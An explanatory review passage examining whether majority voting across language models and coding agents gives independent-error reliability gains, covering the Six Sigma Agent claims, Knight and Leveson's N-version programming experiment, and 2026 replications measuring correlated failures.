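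### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for voting. They claim that their system, built at the company Lyzr, achieves 3.4 defects per million actions, the limit set by the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing, using models that are wrong 5% of the time. The system breaks a business task into small actions and draws five answers to each from GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash at a temperature of 0.7. It groups answers with similar meanings and draws more, up to 13, when the vote is contested.

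The claim depends on three assumptions, which repeated draws on actions with known answers could test.

| Assumption | A test |
|---|---|
| Errors in different draws are independent | Compare how often two draws are both wrong with the product of their error rates |
| Each draw is wrong less than half the time | Estimate the error rate of each action separately, since a low average can hide a few very hard actions |
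| Wrong answers rarely match | Count how often two wrong draws on the same action agree |

Patel and colleagues describe tests on invoices, customer support and contracts, but their appendix derives the defect rates from the binomial formula, which assumes independence. For 13 votes with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 defect per million. The reported 3.4 is the standard's limit rather than a measurement or the formula's result. An experiment would need about 880,000 actions without a defect to show that the rate is below 3.4 per million.

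Other figures in the paper conflict with the claim. Patel and colleagues measured an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and they prove a bound for this case:

failure rate ≤ (1 − r) × failure rate with independent errors + r × error rate of one draw

With r = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the bound is about 4,000 defects per million, more than 1,000 times the claimed rate, though the actual rate could be lower. They also state that 11 votes would tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, which is an algebra error. With 11 votes, even independent draws would produce 5.8 defects per million, which is more than the standard allows. With 13 votes, the same bound guarantees the standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

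Another problem is that the published algorithm stops adding votes as soon as one answer has 60% of them, so if three of the first five answers are wrong and match, it accepts the error and collects no later votes that could correct it. If wrong answers always matched, as the binomial formula assumes, this would happen about 1,160 times per million.

Contested votes are also more common than the assumptions predict. If each draw had an independent 5% chance of error, fewer than four of the five would be right on only 2.3% of actions, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes on about 11%. Some actions may be much harder than average, or the program may sometimes put equivalent answers in different groups. Either would make the calculated defect rate unreliable. Patel and colleagues do acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

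Correlations between models can also be much higher than in their tests. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.85 between open-weight models from different families. These correlations are between hidden scores assumed to lie behind the answers, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.08. At these correlations, if each agent is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many agents would still be wrong 4% to 18% of the time.

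### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification. All the programs run on each input, and a vote decides the output. With three versions, a fault in one does no harm as long as the other two are right. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the method was expensive because N versions cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made extra versions cheap.

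*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, based on 15 conditions about points on a radar screen. They did not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. There were 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

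Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting can still improve reliability when failures are correlated, but by less than one would calculate by assuming independence.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

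In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used five agent programs (including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex), 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, each of which wrote one version.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the versions | Students | Coding agents |
| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python and Rust |
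| Versions that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The ratio of observed to expected joint failures was lower in 2026, at 3.7, but the agents' mistakes were more alike than this suggests. The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance overlaps with the others account for roughly three-quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the Pascal versions alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with the 2.7 expected if the versions had failed independently.

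Most joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. A version with this mistake would wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2. The mistake appeared across models, agent programs and languages.

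Ron and colleagues then simulated majority votes by all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. A single version failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a group of three failed on an average of 131. Voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, but if the versions had failed independently, a group would have failed on an average of only about 0.3 inputs. No failures occurred in 11,844 of the groups.

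The published totals would be explained if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared failures on ten more. That pattern gives exactly 429 joint failures, 11,844 groups without failures and an average of 131 failures per group. In that case, about 31% of the groups contain at least two of the 18 versions and fail on all 419 inputs, while the other groups almost never fail. A vote of all 48 would get the 419 inputs right, because the 30 versions without the mistake would outvote the 18 with it. If more than half of the versions had made the mistake, adding more versions of the same kind would have made the vote worse.

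The experiment covers only one specification, with one program per combination. It also doesn't measure how much programs from the same agent would vary, which matters to a developer who has access to only one model.

### How much of the expected gain is realized

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested both repeated programs from the same model and programs from different models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers drew five programs for each combination at a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the 40.8% that failed any of three basic tests, as a developer would before holding a vote.

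For two programs that fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, the expected number of shared failures under independence is

Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

If one program fails five of 20 tests and another fails four, one shared failure is expected by chance. Three shared failures would be about 2.5 standard deviations above that. In the study, the average excess was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Part of the excess may come from some tests being harder than others, which the formula doesn't account for.

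To measure what these overlaps cost, Nogueira and colleagues divide the gain from voting by the gain that independence would have produced:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program)

Reliability, here the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three votes and 0.91 with five. An effectiveness of 0.44 with five votes implies that reliability would have risen to about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently.

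| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Generating several programs with one model gave only about a quarter of the expected gain. Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made little difference. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five versions.

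Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Counting shared test failures can therefore miss some of the similarity between programs.

A highly effective combination of models can still be less reliable than a single model. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, reached a reliability of 0.97, but single programs from GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.98. A developer who has tests with known answers should compare any proposed vote with the best single model before paying for the extra versions.
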